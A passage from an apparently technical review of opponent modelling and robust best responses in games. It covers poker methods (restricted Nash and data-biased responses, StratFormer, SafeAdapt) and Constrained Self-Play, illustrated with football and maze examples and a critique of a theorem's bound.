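Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, ran into the same coverage problem while trying to reduce simulation. They started from PSRO, which builds up a collection of best responses for each player, much as Li and colleagues did to generate opponents. They recorded one set of games between the current policies and computed every player's best response from it, to avoid running separate practice games for each player. These responses could be poor because the recorded games might not include the states that a good response would visit.

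One of their remedies was to return to the existing policy wherever data were scarce, and another was to make the players deviate while the games were recorded. In Leduc, a small version of poker, a targeted form of the second remedy gave the best balance between accuracy and the number of games. The football team can use the first remedy but not the second, because its rival has already played the matches.

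The team may still be able to choose which recordings to look for. Suppose the ten recorded games have 3,000 steps each, and the left wing is crowded in 0.1% of them, or 30 steps. If the team replaces one recording with a match in which the rival's opponent crowded the left half the time, it gains about 1,500 steps with a crowded left wing. The state's share of the data rises to about 5%, and the ratio for a policy that spends half its time there falls from 500 to about 10. The team would need 500 matches like the original ones to get as many such steps. The new steps would all come from one match against one opponent, so they are less useful than the same number spread over many games. Still, a recording of the rival easily beating an unusual team may help the football team more than another close match between the rival and a conventional one.

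## Limiting the damage by staying close to equilibrium play

If the football team cannot get better recordings, it can limit how much it relies on the clone. One way is to start from equilibrium play, which needs no model of the rival, and depart from it only as far as the evidence justifies. Most research on this approach comes from poker, where good approximations to equilibrium exist and opponents can exploit a player who deviates from them.

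### Counting actions and responding

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tested a poker version of BC-First called frequentist best response. They used two-player limit Texas Hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they computed strategies in a smaller version that treats similar hands as identical.

The method counts how often the target agent folds, calls or raises in each situation of the smaller game, and uses these frequencies as the opponent model. If the target agent never faced a situation, the method assumes it would call. The learner then computes an exact best response to the model.

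Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million recorded hands, although 1 million still gave reasonable results. They chose to record the target agent against a trivial program that called and raised with equal probability, because this led the agent through a wide range of betting sequences. The method needed considerably more hands when the agent played against itself or near-equilibrium programs.

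Winnings are measured in millibets per hand, or thousandths of the smaller bet size. A player who always folds loses 750. Each response won a lot from the program it was built to beat, but most lost heavily to others. The response to A60, for example, won 2,170 from A60 and lost between 305 and 701 to each of the seven other programs. A60 is a weak player that lost 93 to a near-equilibrium program, yet it beat all the responses built against the six other modelled programs.

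Even a small change of opponent made a response win much less. The programs S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the response to S1399 won 75, about 30% less than the 106 won by the response to S1239 itself.

### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' solution was to plan for an opponent who follows the model only some of the time. Before each game, a biased coin that the learner cannot see decides how the opponent will play. With probability $p$ it must follow the model $\mu$, and otherwise it may play however it likes. The learner's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is the restricted Nash response. In a zero-sum game, it maximises

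$$p\,J(\pi,\mu) + (1-p)\min_{\rho} J(\pi,\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is any policy that the free opponent could use. With $p = 0$ this is equilibrium play, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. The football team could approximate it with $p = 0.75$ by playing three quarters of its practice matches against the frozen clone and the rest against an opponent that trains to beat it, without telling the response policy which one it faces.

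Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens in between. Suppose the model always plays rock.

| Value of $p$ | Learner's strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Average result against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | +1 | −1 |

When $p$ is below 1/3, the free opponent can add enough paper and scissors to make all three moves equally common overall, which leaves nothing to exploit. Above 1/3, rock is too common for the free opponent to balance out, so the learner gains by playing more paper, but it still plays some rock in case the free opponent chooses scissors. Above 2/3, rock is so common that paper is best even if the free opponent always plays scissors.

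The first step away from equilibrium offers the better trade-off, because it gains 0.67 and risks 0.33, while the second gains only another 0.33 and risks another 0.67. A learner could also compromise by choosing at random before each round between always-paper and equilibrium play. But with the same worst-case loss as the first step, 0.33, that mixture would gain only 0.33 from the rock player.

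Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response does. Suppose one did. It would do better whenever the coin makes the opponent follow the model, and at least as well when the opponent is free, because the free opponent already inflicts the restricted Nash response's worst-case loss. It would therefore do better overall in the modified game, which contradicts the restricted Nash response being optimal there.

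*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) shows a drawback of setting $p$. In small games, the strategy stays the same over a range of values and then jumps. If a learner is willing to risk 0.2 in rock-paper-scissors, no value of $p$ singles out a suitable strategy. By limiting the worst-case loss directly, the learner can play rock 33% of the time, paper 53% and scissors 13%, which earns 0.4 from the rock player. Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling had proposed such a limit in 2004, but it required too much computation even in moderately sized games.

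Damer and Gini also extend the idea to games that are not zero-sum, where an opponent who maximises its own reward is not necessarily the one who harms the learner most. Their method uses a weight like $p$ to guard against the self-interested opponent and a separate limit on the loss to guard against the harmful one.

In the poker experiments, Johanson and colleagues set $p$ separately for each target agent so that the response would lose at most about 100 millibets per hand in the smaller game. The table compares the results with those of frequentist best response. The averages cover eight opponents, including the target agent and the near-equilibrium program.

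| Target agent | Best response: won from target | Restricted response: won from target | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

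The restricted responses did about as well overall as the near-equilibrium program, which averaged 56, and they won more than it did from the agents they were built to beat. Caution reduced winnings most against the weakest players. The restricted response gave up nearly three quarters of the possible winnings against A60.

Johanson and colleagues also built a program that chose among four of these responses during a match, based on how well each was doing. They tested it in 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that it had no model of. It won more than the near-equilibrium program did when it used restricted responses, but it did poorly when it used ordinary best responses.

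### Why one level of trust is not enough

Those experiments used a great deal of data. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) tests the effect of using less. The target agent was a slightly too aggressive program similar to one called Orange, and no strategy in the smaller game could win more than 28 millibets per game from it. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising $p$ made the restricted response easier to exploit and less profitable against the target agent, so it did worse than equilibrium play.

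More data did not remove the problem entirely. With a million games, raising $p$ kept increasing the response's winnings against the model, while its winnings against the real agent eventually fell. Recordings of the target agent playing itself were useless even with a million games, because the model defaulted to calling in the many situations they did not cover.

The restricted Nash response guards against an opponent who departs from the model in any state, but it applies the same confidence $p$ to every state, whether that state has thousands of observations or none. In the maze game, player 2 earns 16 against the clone by heading for the exit worth 16, but loses 4 with the same plan against a worst-case opponent. The plan's value under the restricted Nash response is therefore $16p - 4(1-p)$. This exceeds the safe plan's value of 1 whenever $p$ is above 1/4, even though no recording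 shows how player 1 reacts to the riskier plan.

A learner could avoid this mistake by keeping $p$ below 1/4. But in rock-paper-scissors, a learner with any $p$ below 1/3 ignores an opponent who has thrown rock a thousand times in a row, so no single value handles both cases well.

### Trust that depends on the number of observations

Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, sets the level of trust separately at each decision point. In the modified game, the opponent's probability of taking action $b$ in state $s$ is

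$$w(s)\,\mu(b \mid s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,\rho(b \mid s)$$

where $\rho$ is again free to do its worst, and $w(s)$ depends on how often the target agent acted in $s$ in the recordings. If it never did, $w(s)$ is zero. The learner then prepares for the worst in that state, as it would in equilibrium play, and the model no longer needs a default action.

In the maze, $w(s)$ drops to zero once player 2 leaves the recorded route. If player 1 still has time to reach its nearer exit, heading for 16 is then worth −4, so the learner chooses the safe plan. Against the rock player, a thousand observations bring $w(s)$ close to 1, so the learner plays paper. Using $w(s)$ addresses the small-data problem more directly than lowering $p$, because the learner becomes cautious only where it has little data. Constrained Self-Play takes the same precaution with a trained adversary.

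Johanson and Bowling compared four rules for setting $w(s)$ from the number of observations, $n$. The first gave full trust after one observation, the second gave full trust after ten, and the third raised trust in equal steps up to ten observations. The fourth set $w(s)$ to $n/(n+1)$. They also multiplied each rule's value by a maximum between 0 and 1, so they could trade profit against safety as they had with $p$.

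The rule that required only one observation still overfitted, so removing the default action was not enough. Frequencies based on a few observations are unreliable too. The other three rules did not overfit, even with the maximum set to 1. With only 100 or 1,000 games, the rule with equal steps gained very little over equilibrium play, but it also added little exposure as long as the maximum was below 1. It could also use the self-play recordings, although it did better with games against an opponent that never folded.

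The rule $n/(n+1)$ is equivalent to using a Dirichlet prior with one imaginary observation and preparing for whichever observation would hurt the learner most. If the football rival passed all ten times it was in some position, the learner would plan for a pass with probability 10/11 and for the most damaging alternative with probability 1/11. In a position that never came up, the learner has only the imaginary observation, so it plans entirely for the most damaging action.

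With ten football recordings, most exact positions appear once or not at all, so a data-biased response would stay close to equilibrium play nearly everywhere. To learn more from the recordings, the team would have to group similar positions, as the poker researchers did with similar hands. Football also has too many positions for the team to solve the modified game exactly.

### An opponent model pulled towards strong play

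Neural networks can approximate the same compromise. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, fitted an opponent model to ten recorded games and discouraged it from departing too far from strong play. They used two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". In each, two agents control different parts of the body, and one tries to move it forward while the other tries to move it backward.

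Before collecting any recordings, they trained five policies for each side against one another. These two ensembles served as a rough substitute for equilibrium play. They also trained an exploiter to beat the learner's ensemble, then froze it and used it as the target agent. The learner had never trained against this exploiter and had only ten recorded games of 500 steps each to learn from.

The opponent model then trained on three objectives at once:

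- A cloning term rewards agreement with the target agent's recorded actions.
- An ensemble term uses GAIL to reward imitation of the opponents' ensemble.
- A reinforcement learning term rewards beating the learner.

The learner trained against this model as it changed. In states the ten games never reached, the last two terms have more influence on the model's behaviour.

Shen and How tested the learner against the frozen target agent and against a second exploiter, which began as a copy of the target agent but kept training to beat the learner. They scored adaptation on a scale where 0 is the result of training against the ensemble alone and 1 is the result of training directly against the target agent. The robustness scale is reversed, so training against the ensemble scores 1 and training against the target agent scores 0.

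| Opponent model | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without the ensemble term | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without the cloning term | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without the reinforcement learning term | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The full method got at least half of the possible benefit from ten games and kept most or all of the ensemble's robustness. Without the ensemble term, the learner adapted better to the target agent but became easier to exploit than one trained directly on the target agent. That version resembles Constrained Self-Play in form because it combines cloning with an adversarial reward. Based on its scores, an adversarial model that agrees with the recordings may prepare a learner for the target agent without protecting it from an opponent that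 adapts.

The reinforcement learning term mattered a lot for the ant but not for the swimmer. Shen and How suspect that it helps by exposing the learner's weaknesses during training, so the learner can correct them. Their results probably overstate how well the method works, because they chose the weights of the three terms by looking at results against both exploiters, whereas the football team could not tune its weights against the real rival.

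### Deciding how far to deviate

Several methods published in 2026 adjust the amount of caution automatically. The papers mostly use Leduc, a small version of poker in which a computer can calculate exact best responses.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, base it on how weak the opponent is. They trained a transformer on 50 opponents made by distorting an equilibrium strategy. For each one, the network learned to imitate a blend of equilibrium play and the best response to that opponent. If $\varepsilon$ is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds (a standard poker bet) per hand, the weight on equilibrium play is

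$$\lambda = 0.35\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right)$$

An opponent with an exploitability of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.175, and one at 0.4 or above gets zero. During play, the network takes as input how often the opponent has folded, called and raised so far, but not $\varepsilon$, and adapts to those frequencies.

Against 12 new opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did. Most of this gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against which it gained 0.821. Against the other 11, the average gain was about 0.04. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12, and its largest loss, 0.171, was against a moderately weak player who called too often.

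Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it did only 0.05 worse against the equilibrium strategy than that strategy does against itself. This is weak evidence of safety, since even a player who always picks paper in rock-paper-scissors loses nothing on average to an equilibrium player. Basing caution on the opponent's weakness also leaves out how much the learner knows, and an opponent may be very weak in ways that ten recorded games do not reveal.

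*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the learner a fixed budget $B$ for departing from equilibrium over a whole session. Each decision uses up some of the budget, depending on how far the learner's policy is from the equilibrium policy, as measured by KL divergence. Once the budget runs out, the learner returns to equilibrium play. If the total return for a session lies between $-U$ and $U$, the learner's average return per session against any opponent differs from that of equilibrium play by at most $U\sqrt{2B}$. With $U = 1$ and $B = 0.02$, the difference is at most 0.2.

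A learned model estimates whether the learner should use the budget now or save it for a better opportunity. The controller also stops deviating when the opponent's recent behaviour no longer resembles its earlier behaviour. This matters if the opponent changes its policy, for example by playing badly on purpose and then switching. In a test against an opponent that switched this way, SafeAdapt recovered within about 12 hands, compared with 42 for a method that only counts actions.

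Hu and colleagues also ran the older methods on Leduc. The table shows each method's change in payoff relative to equilibrium play.

| Method | Average against weak opponents | Against its worst opponent in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model | +0.110 | −0.185 |
| Restricted Nash response | +0.041 | −0.042 |
| Data-biased response | +0.049 | −0.054 |
| StratFormer | +0.066 | −0.045 |
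| SafeAdapt | +0.072 | −0.013 |

Every method gives up some of the best response's gain and avoids most of its loss. The ranking is less certain, because SafeAdapt's inventors ran all the tests and the table shows only one setting of each older method. A different $p$ would have given the restricted Nash response a different balance between gain and loss.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a method that deviates from equilibrium only on statistical evidence and then checks the result. It plays equilibrium until a confidence interval shows that the opponent takes some action at least 10 percentage points more or less often than an equilibrium player would. It then assumes the opponent deviates from equilibrium as little as the interval allows. For example, if an equilibrium player would raise 10% of the time and the interval for this opponent runs from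 30% to 50%, the method assumes the opponent raises about 30% of the time.

The method computes restricted responses to this model at several values of $p$. Before playing a response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against that response, and rejects any that could lose more than 0.15 chips per hand. A bad model can therefore reduce the learner's profit, but it cannot push the average loss beyond this limit, even if the opponent adapts.

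By the end of 800 hands against each of 24 Leduc opponents, the method's average gain was 0.209 chips per hand, compared with 1.169 for a player who knew each opponent's strategy. A fixed $p$ of 0.5 gained nearly as much, 0.193, and also happened to stay within the limit. Choosing by coin toss between equilibrium play and a best response to the same model gained slightly more, 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand against it.

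Half of the 24 opponents made small errors everywhere rather than a few large ones. The method found something to exploit in only one of these 12 after 800 hands, and in seven after 5,000. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a change in an action's frequency from 10% to 28% takes about a thousand observations. Ten football recordings would rarely supply that many independent observations of one kind of decision, so the team would mostly play equilibrium. The team also could not calculate a perfect opponent's winnings in football, so it would not have the guarantee.

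## Training the opponent model as an adversary

Most of the poker methods need a game small enough for a computer to find exact responses, or at least a good equilibrium policy to fall back on, and the football team has neither. Wu and colleagues designed Constrained Self-Play (CSP) for this situation. CSP trains the opponent model alongside the response policy instead of freezing it. The model must act like the target agent in the recorded states, but in all other states it learns to harm the response policy's performance as much as it can.

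### The worst opponent that fits the recordings

Let $\mathcal{C}_D$ be the set of policies consistent with the recordings $D$. The learner looks for the policy that does best against the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{C}_D} J(\pi,\mu)$$

This is a zero-sum game in which the opponent must choose its action in any recorded state with the same probabilities as the target agent. Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response solves the same game if the trust $w(s)$ is 1 in every recorded state and 0 in all others.

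The target agent is consistent with its own recordings, so the minimum includes it. The real result $J(\pi,\pi_B)$ therefore cannot be lower than the worst case. If training finds the worst consistent opponent, practice results are more likely to be too low, whereas with BC-First they tend to be too high.

To see where the pessimism enters, Wu and colleagues split the return into two parts. The first, $J_D$, is the reward from every step up to and including the one that first takes play into an unrecorded state. The second, $J_F$, is all the reward after that. Every consistent model acts exactly like the target agent until play leaves the recorded states, so $J_D$ is the same for all of them, and the objective becomes

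$$\max_{\pi}\Big[\,J_D(\pi,\pi_B) + \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{C}_D} J_F(\pi,\mu)\Big]$$

The learner can therefore give full value to a weakness shown in the recordings, and is pessimistic only about what happens after play leaves the recorded states. If play later returns to a recorded state, the reward there is still part of $J_F$, but the model must again act like the target agent.

Suppose the football team has three plans. The first stays in recorded states and earns 0.25 on average. The second earns 0.1 before leaving them and at least 0.2 afterwards, whatever the rival does. The third also earns 0.1 before leaving, but its later reward could be anything from −0.5 to 0.7. The worst cases are 0.25, 0.3 and −0.4, so the team should choose the second plan. This is a risk-free deviation, like going for the exit worth 1 in the maze. Despite the name, the worst outcome of such a deviation can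 still be a loss if the recorded plans lose more.

A learner that falls back whenever it has little data would miss the second plan. When Bighashdel and colleagues made their policies fall back this way, the results were better than when the lack of data was ignored, but still poor compared with training each response in its own practice games.

### The algorithm

The exact objective requires the model to match the target agent perfectly in every recorded state. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, particularly when the agent randomises and the data are limited. They first relax the requirement by allowing a small difference in each recorded state, measured by the KL divergence

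$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_B \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_b \pi_B(b \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_B(b \mid s)}{\mu(b \mid s)}$$

which is zero when the two policies are the same. The learner cannot compute this either, since it doesn't know $\pi_B$. But with enough recordings, the model that minimises the cloning loss $L(\mu)$ also minimises the average divergence, so CSP uses that loss as a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu}\ \big\{ J(\pi,\mu) + \kappa\, L(\mu) \big\}$$

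The coefficient $\kappa$ determines how much a departure from the recorded actions costs the model. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The learner sets up the response policy $\pi$ and the opponent model $\mu$. Each has its own critic, a network that estimates how much reward that side will collect from a given state onwards.
2. It plays a batch of simulated games between $\pi$ and $\mu$.
3. On the response policy's turn, it compares what followed each action with the critic's estimate. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, then refits the critic to the new results.
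4. After another batch of games, it is the model's turn. The update is the same, except that the model's reward is the negative of the response policy's. The learner also draws a random batch of recorded states and actions, and adjusts the model to give those actions higher probability, with strength $\kappa$.
5. The turns alternate until the policies stop changing.

Both updates use MAPPO, a team version of the standard algorithm PPO, which limits how much a single update can change an action's probability. The critic receives the whole state of the game, while each player acts on what it can observe. The reward stays negated even when the target agent is a partner.

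The recordings influence the response policy only through the opponent model's behaviour, so the policy is not trained to imitate the target agent's recorded opponents, who may have played badly.

### How tightly to hold the model to the recordings

With $\kappa = 0$, the recordings drop out and CSP becomes plain self-play. To see what happens in between, take a recorded position where the football rival shoots 20% of the time and otherwise passes. Suppose a shot costs the team 1 more than a pass does. An adversarial model would like to shoot every time, but the penalty pulls it back towards 20%. If the position makes up the same share of practice play as of recorded play, the probability $q$ that balances the two satisfies

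$$q - 0.2 = \frac{q(1-q)}{\kappa}$$

| Coefficient $\kappa$ | Probability that the model shoots |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0 | 100% |

With low values, the team prepares for a rival that shoots far more than the real one does, so it gains less than it could have.

The balance also depends on how often practice visits the position, because the algorithm averages the model's reward over practice steps and the penalty over recorded steps. If the position makes up 10% of practice steps but 0.1% of recorded steps, a coefficient of 10 has the same effect there as 0.1 would have in the table, and the model shoots 92% of the time. The penalty therefore constrains the model only weakly in a position that appears once or twice in ten recordings if the response policy keeps returning to it. This is a little like the data-biased response, which also gives less weight to the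 recordings in rarely seen states. But the relaxed objective limits the divergence in every recorded state, whereas the penalty controls only an average.

A very large coefficient has the opposite fault. For a given response policy, the trained model minimises $J + \kappa L$, so its total can't exceed the total for the target agent's own policy. Rearranging gives

$$J(\pi,\pi_B) \;\ge\; J(\pi,\mu) - \kappa\,\big[L(\pi_B) - L(\mu)\big]$$

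The bracket is positive if the model fits the recordings better than the target agent's true probabilities do, which happens when a network memorises random choices. If the target agent always chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, its true probabilities have a loss of about 0.5 on the recordings, while a model that has memorised the recordings has a loss near zero. With $\kappa = 4$, the real result could then be 2 lower than the practice result. If returns lie between −1 and 1, two results can never differ by more than 2, so the practice result guarantees nothing about the real one.

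In practice, when the cloning term dominates every update, a neural network may learn little from the adversarial reward, even about unrecorded states. The model then behaves much like an ordinary clone, and the method becomes closer to BC-First.

Wu and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.003 in a chase game, 0.1 in a contest between two simulated robots, 5 in football and 10 in the maze, but give no rule for choosing it. Part of the variation probably reflects the different reward scales, so we cannot use the coefficients to compare how cautious the models are across games. To check its own choice, the football team could compare the model's loss on held-out games with an ordinary clone's. A much higher loss would suggest that the model strays too far from the recorded play, and a training loss far below the held-out loss would suggest that it is memorising the training games.

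### The second maze case

In the first maze case, CSP and self-play both chose the safe exit worth 1. That result alone could mean that CSP is always cautious, so Wu and colleagues built the second case to test this.

The maze is the same, but player 1 is now reckless and heads for 64 whatever player 2 does. In some of the recorded games player 2 heads for 256, as before, and in the others, which are new, it heads for 16. The table splits each plan's worst case into the reward before and after play leaves the recorded states.

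| Player 2 heads for | First recordings: before + after | Total | Second recordings: before + after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 − 4 | −4 | 16 + 0 | 16 |
| 256 | −64 + 0 | −64 | −64 + 0 | −64 |

Only the middle row changes. In the first case, the recordings don't prevent the model from turning towards 4 when player 2 sets off for 16, and it learns to make that turn. In the second, the recordings cover the whole race, and the penalty keeps the model heading for 64. Player 2 arrives first and collects 16.

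CSP chose 16 in this case, with the same settings as before, including the coefficient of 10. Self-play again earned 1 because it does not use the recordings. A policy that stayed within the data also earned 16, as did BC-First, whose clone's guess happened to be right. The case shows that CSP can exploit a weakness it has seen, but not that it does so better than simpler methods. Of the four methods, only CSP got the best available result in both cases.

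The result also relies on player 1 being predictable. Suppose player 1 heads for 4 instead of 64 with probability $p$. Going for 16 then earns $16(1-p) - 4p$ on average, which is better than 1 as long as $p$ is below 0.75. If $p$ were exactly 0.75, a single recording would still show player 1 heading for 64 a quarter of the time, but three recordings in a row would show this less than 2% of the time. Three such recordings are therefore fairly good evidence that 16 is the better plan. A single recording is not, but the definition of a recorded state doesn't distinguish between one recording and three.

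### What the guarantee is worth

Wu and colleagues prove a bound on what the learner loses by allowing a divergence of up to $\delta$ in the recorded states. Let $\pi^*$ be the solution to the exact objective and $\tilde\pi$ the solution to the relaxed one, and let $R_M$ be the largest return, positive or negative, that the learner can get. Then

$$\min_{\mu \in \mathcal{C}_D} J(\tilde\pi,\mu) \;\ge\; \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{C}_D} J(\pi^*,\mu) - R_M\sqrt{2\delta}\left(1 + \frac{2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

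With a discount factor of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01, the last term is about 28 times $R_M$. Two returns cannot differ by more than twice $R_M$, so the bound is true of any two returns and therefore useless. With a divergence of 0.0001, the term falls to about 4% of $R_M$, which would be a useful guarantee.

But the formula appears to be wrong for small divergences. At one point, the proof sums an error over all future time steps, weighted by the discount. Those weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 here, but the proof uses 1 instead.

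A small game shows the problem. At each step, the opponent ends the game in the learner's favour with probability 5%, ends it against the learner with probability 5%, and otherwise continues. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so $R_M$ is 1. If the two probabilities change to 4.9% and 5.1%, the divergence is 0.00002 and the learner's average result falls by 0.018, although the inequality behind the theorem allows a fall of at most 0.009.

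A standard argument gives $R_M\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$ instead. That is 14 times $R_M$ for a divergence of 0.01 and 1.4 times $R_M$ for 0.0001. Reaching 4% of $R_M$ would take a divergence of about 0.00000008. The correction does not affect the algorithm, and the loss still shrinks to zero as the model approaches the target agent in the recorded states.

Ten recordings are far too few to reach divergences this small. If the target agent chooses between two actions at random and the learner estimates the probabilities from $n$ visits, the divergence averages about $1/(2n)$. A divergence of 0.0001 therefore takes around 5,000 visits to the state, and the theorem requires that accuracy in every recorded state. The learner also can't check whether it has met the condition, because it sees only the actions the agent happened to take.

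Wu and colleagues define consistency only over the recorded pairs of state and action, which causes a related difficulty. If the rival passes 80% of the time in some position and every recorded visit shows a pass, a consistent model must also pass 80% of the time, but the definition doesn't specify how to divide the other 20% among the remaining actions. Two consistent models could therefore behave differently before play leaves the recorded states, and $J_D$ would then differ between them. The split works only if the model matches the rival's probability for every action in those states.

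Johanson and Bowling's poker experiments suggest that this matters in practice. Their rule of full trust after a single observation overfitted, and exact consistency amounts to the same rule when the learner uses recorded frequencies. CSP's softer penalty may reduce the problem, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

### Training against a disturbance

Training against an adversary to prepare for unknown conditions is older than CSP. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) used it to prepare simulated robots for differences between the simulator and the real world. A second agent pushes on chosen parts of the robot, such as its feet, and earns reward only when the robot does badly. The robot's policy trains first while the adversary's stays fixed, then they switch, and the cycle repeats.

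The researchers rejected a fixed adversary because the robot could overfit to that adversary's actions. BC-First has the same weakness. For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies from different random starts. In the four walking and swimming tasks, adversarial training raised the average reward even with no disturbance during testing. The best policies improved by 7–8% in two of these tasks and stayed about the same in the other two. Adversarially trained policies also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground.

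The main difference from CSP is what limits the adversary. Pinto and colleagues cap the force of its pushes, so its power is limited equally everywhere. They warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. Wu and colleagues point out that robust methods usually keep the test conditions within a certain distance of the training conditions, whereas CSP sets no such limit on the opponent outside the data. If a football opponent model could win from any unrecorded position, the response policy would learn to avoid all of those positions and would not learn which ones are worth trying against the real rival.

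Both methods also depend on the alternating updates converging. The theorem for CSP applies only at convergence, and Wu and colleagues do not prove that training converges. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if each side switches fully to its best response on its turn, the updates cycle endlessly from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. Smaller steps can also cycle.

Robust reinforcement learning has had this problem in practice. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites findings that adversarial training can be unstable even in linear systems with quadratic costs, about the simplest setting that control theorists study. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes the worst-case solution as typically hard to find and proposes rewarding randomness in the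 policies to make the problem easier. CSP's updates include a small reward for randomness, but this does not guarantee convergence.

If training stops early, the model may not be the most damaging opponent consistent with the recorded games, so the practice result is no longer a lower bound on the response policy's performance against such opponents. The football team can test for this by freezing the response policy and training a new opponent model against it with the same cloning penalty. If the new model does more damage than the old one, training had not finished. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that training had finished, as with any failed attack.

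### Training an adversarial model of the environment

A closer relative comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has no simulator. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train a model of the environment that predicts the next state and reward. They first fit it to the data in the usual way. Then they alternate between improving the policy inside the model and changing the model to make the policy do worse. The model's loss is

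$$\lambda V - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \hat T(s', r \mid s, a)\big]$$

where $V$ is the policy's value in the model and $\hat T$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded outcome. This has the same form as the loss for CSP's opponent model, with the weight on the adversarial term instead of the cloning term, so a small $\lambda$ corresponds to a large $\kappa$.

Rigter and colleagues argue that with a small $\lambda$, the fitting term dominates within the dataset and the adversarial term dominates outside it. This is exactly right for a model with separate entries for recorded and unrecorded states. But a neural network uses the same parameters for both, so the fitting term also shapes predictions outside the data, and the adversarial term can disturb predictions inside it. Likewise, in CSP, a network that has learned from recordings to head for 64 will tend to do the same when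 player 2 goes somewhere new, and training has to overcome that tendency before the model can represent the worst case. Training did overcome it in the first maze case, but we can't check this in football because nobody can calculate the true worst case.

The published results support the adversarial term, but not on every dataset. Across 12 datasets of simulated robot movement, the method's total score was 826 with the term and 694 without it. On some of the datasets, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which removes the adversary. This agrees with the observation that BC-First can be enough when the recordings are varied. Rigter and colleagues suggest finding out which problems don't need the adversary.

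They chose among three settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the real environment, which the football team cannot do with its rival. When they instead chose by the size and stability of the value estimates during training, which doesn't require the real environment, the total dropped only to 785. A similar check might help to set CSP's coefficient, although nobody seems to have tried it.

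Access to a simulator makes CSP's worst case much milder than RAMBO's. RAMBO's adversarial environment model can predict any outcome outside the data, including one where player 2 walks towards the exit and never arrives. CSP uses the real rules of the maze, so its adversary controls only what player 1 does and cannot stop player 2 from collecting 1. Without known rules, the learner could rarely establish that a deviation is risk-free.

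### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The recordings from the first maze case fit both the careful player 1 of that case and the reckless player 1 of the second. Given those recordings, CSP would take the exit worth 1 against either player. BC-First would lose 4 against the careful player but earn 16 against the reckless one.

CSP does 5 better than BC-First against the careful player and 15 worse against the reckless player, so BC-First has the higher average if the learner thinks the chance of a reckless player is above one in four. The restricted Nash response also switches plans when $p$ is 1/4. CSP in effect assumes that the opponent is the careful player, regardless of how likely that is.

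Real opponents are rarely at their most dangerous in exactly the states missing from the recordings, but CSP's objective prepares for opponents that are. A football rival that defends poorly in every recorded position probably won't defend perfectly when a team crowds the left, even if no recording shows that situation. The objective also makes no use of recordings of similar positions, except where the network happens to generalise from them.

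Wu and colleagues accept this limitation, noting that worst-case performance may not always be necessary because real participants are not fully rational. One remedy they suggest, but have not tested, is to use CSP to train several response policies, each against a different type of opponent, and switch between them during play as evidence about the opponent's type comes in.

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) develops a similar idea for policies under attack. A policy trained only against the strongest attack may do needlessly badly against weaker ones. The learner could adapt to the attack it meets, but no efficient algorithm can always do this well when choosing among all possible policies. The paper therefore prepares a small set of policies in advance and, during play, changes only the weight on each as rewards arrive, which takes little computation.

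A single football match gives the team few goals to learn from, so the team would probably have to judge its policies by a more frequent event, such as the rival winning the ball.

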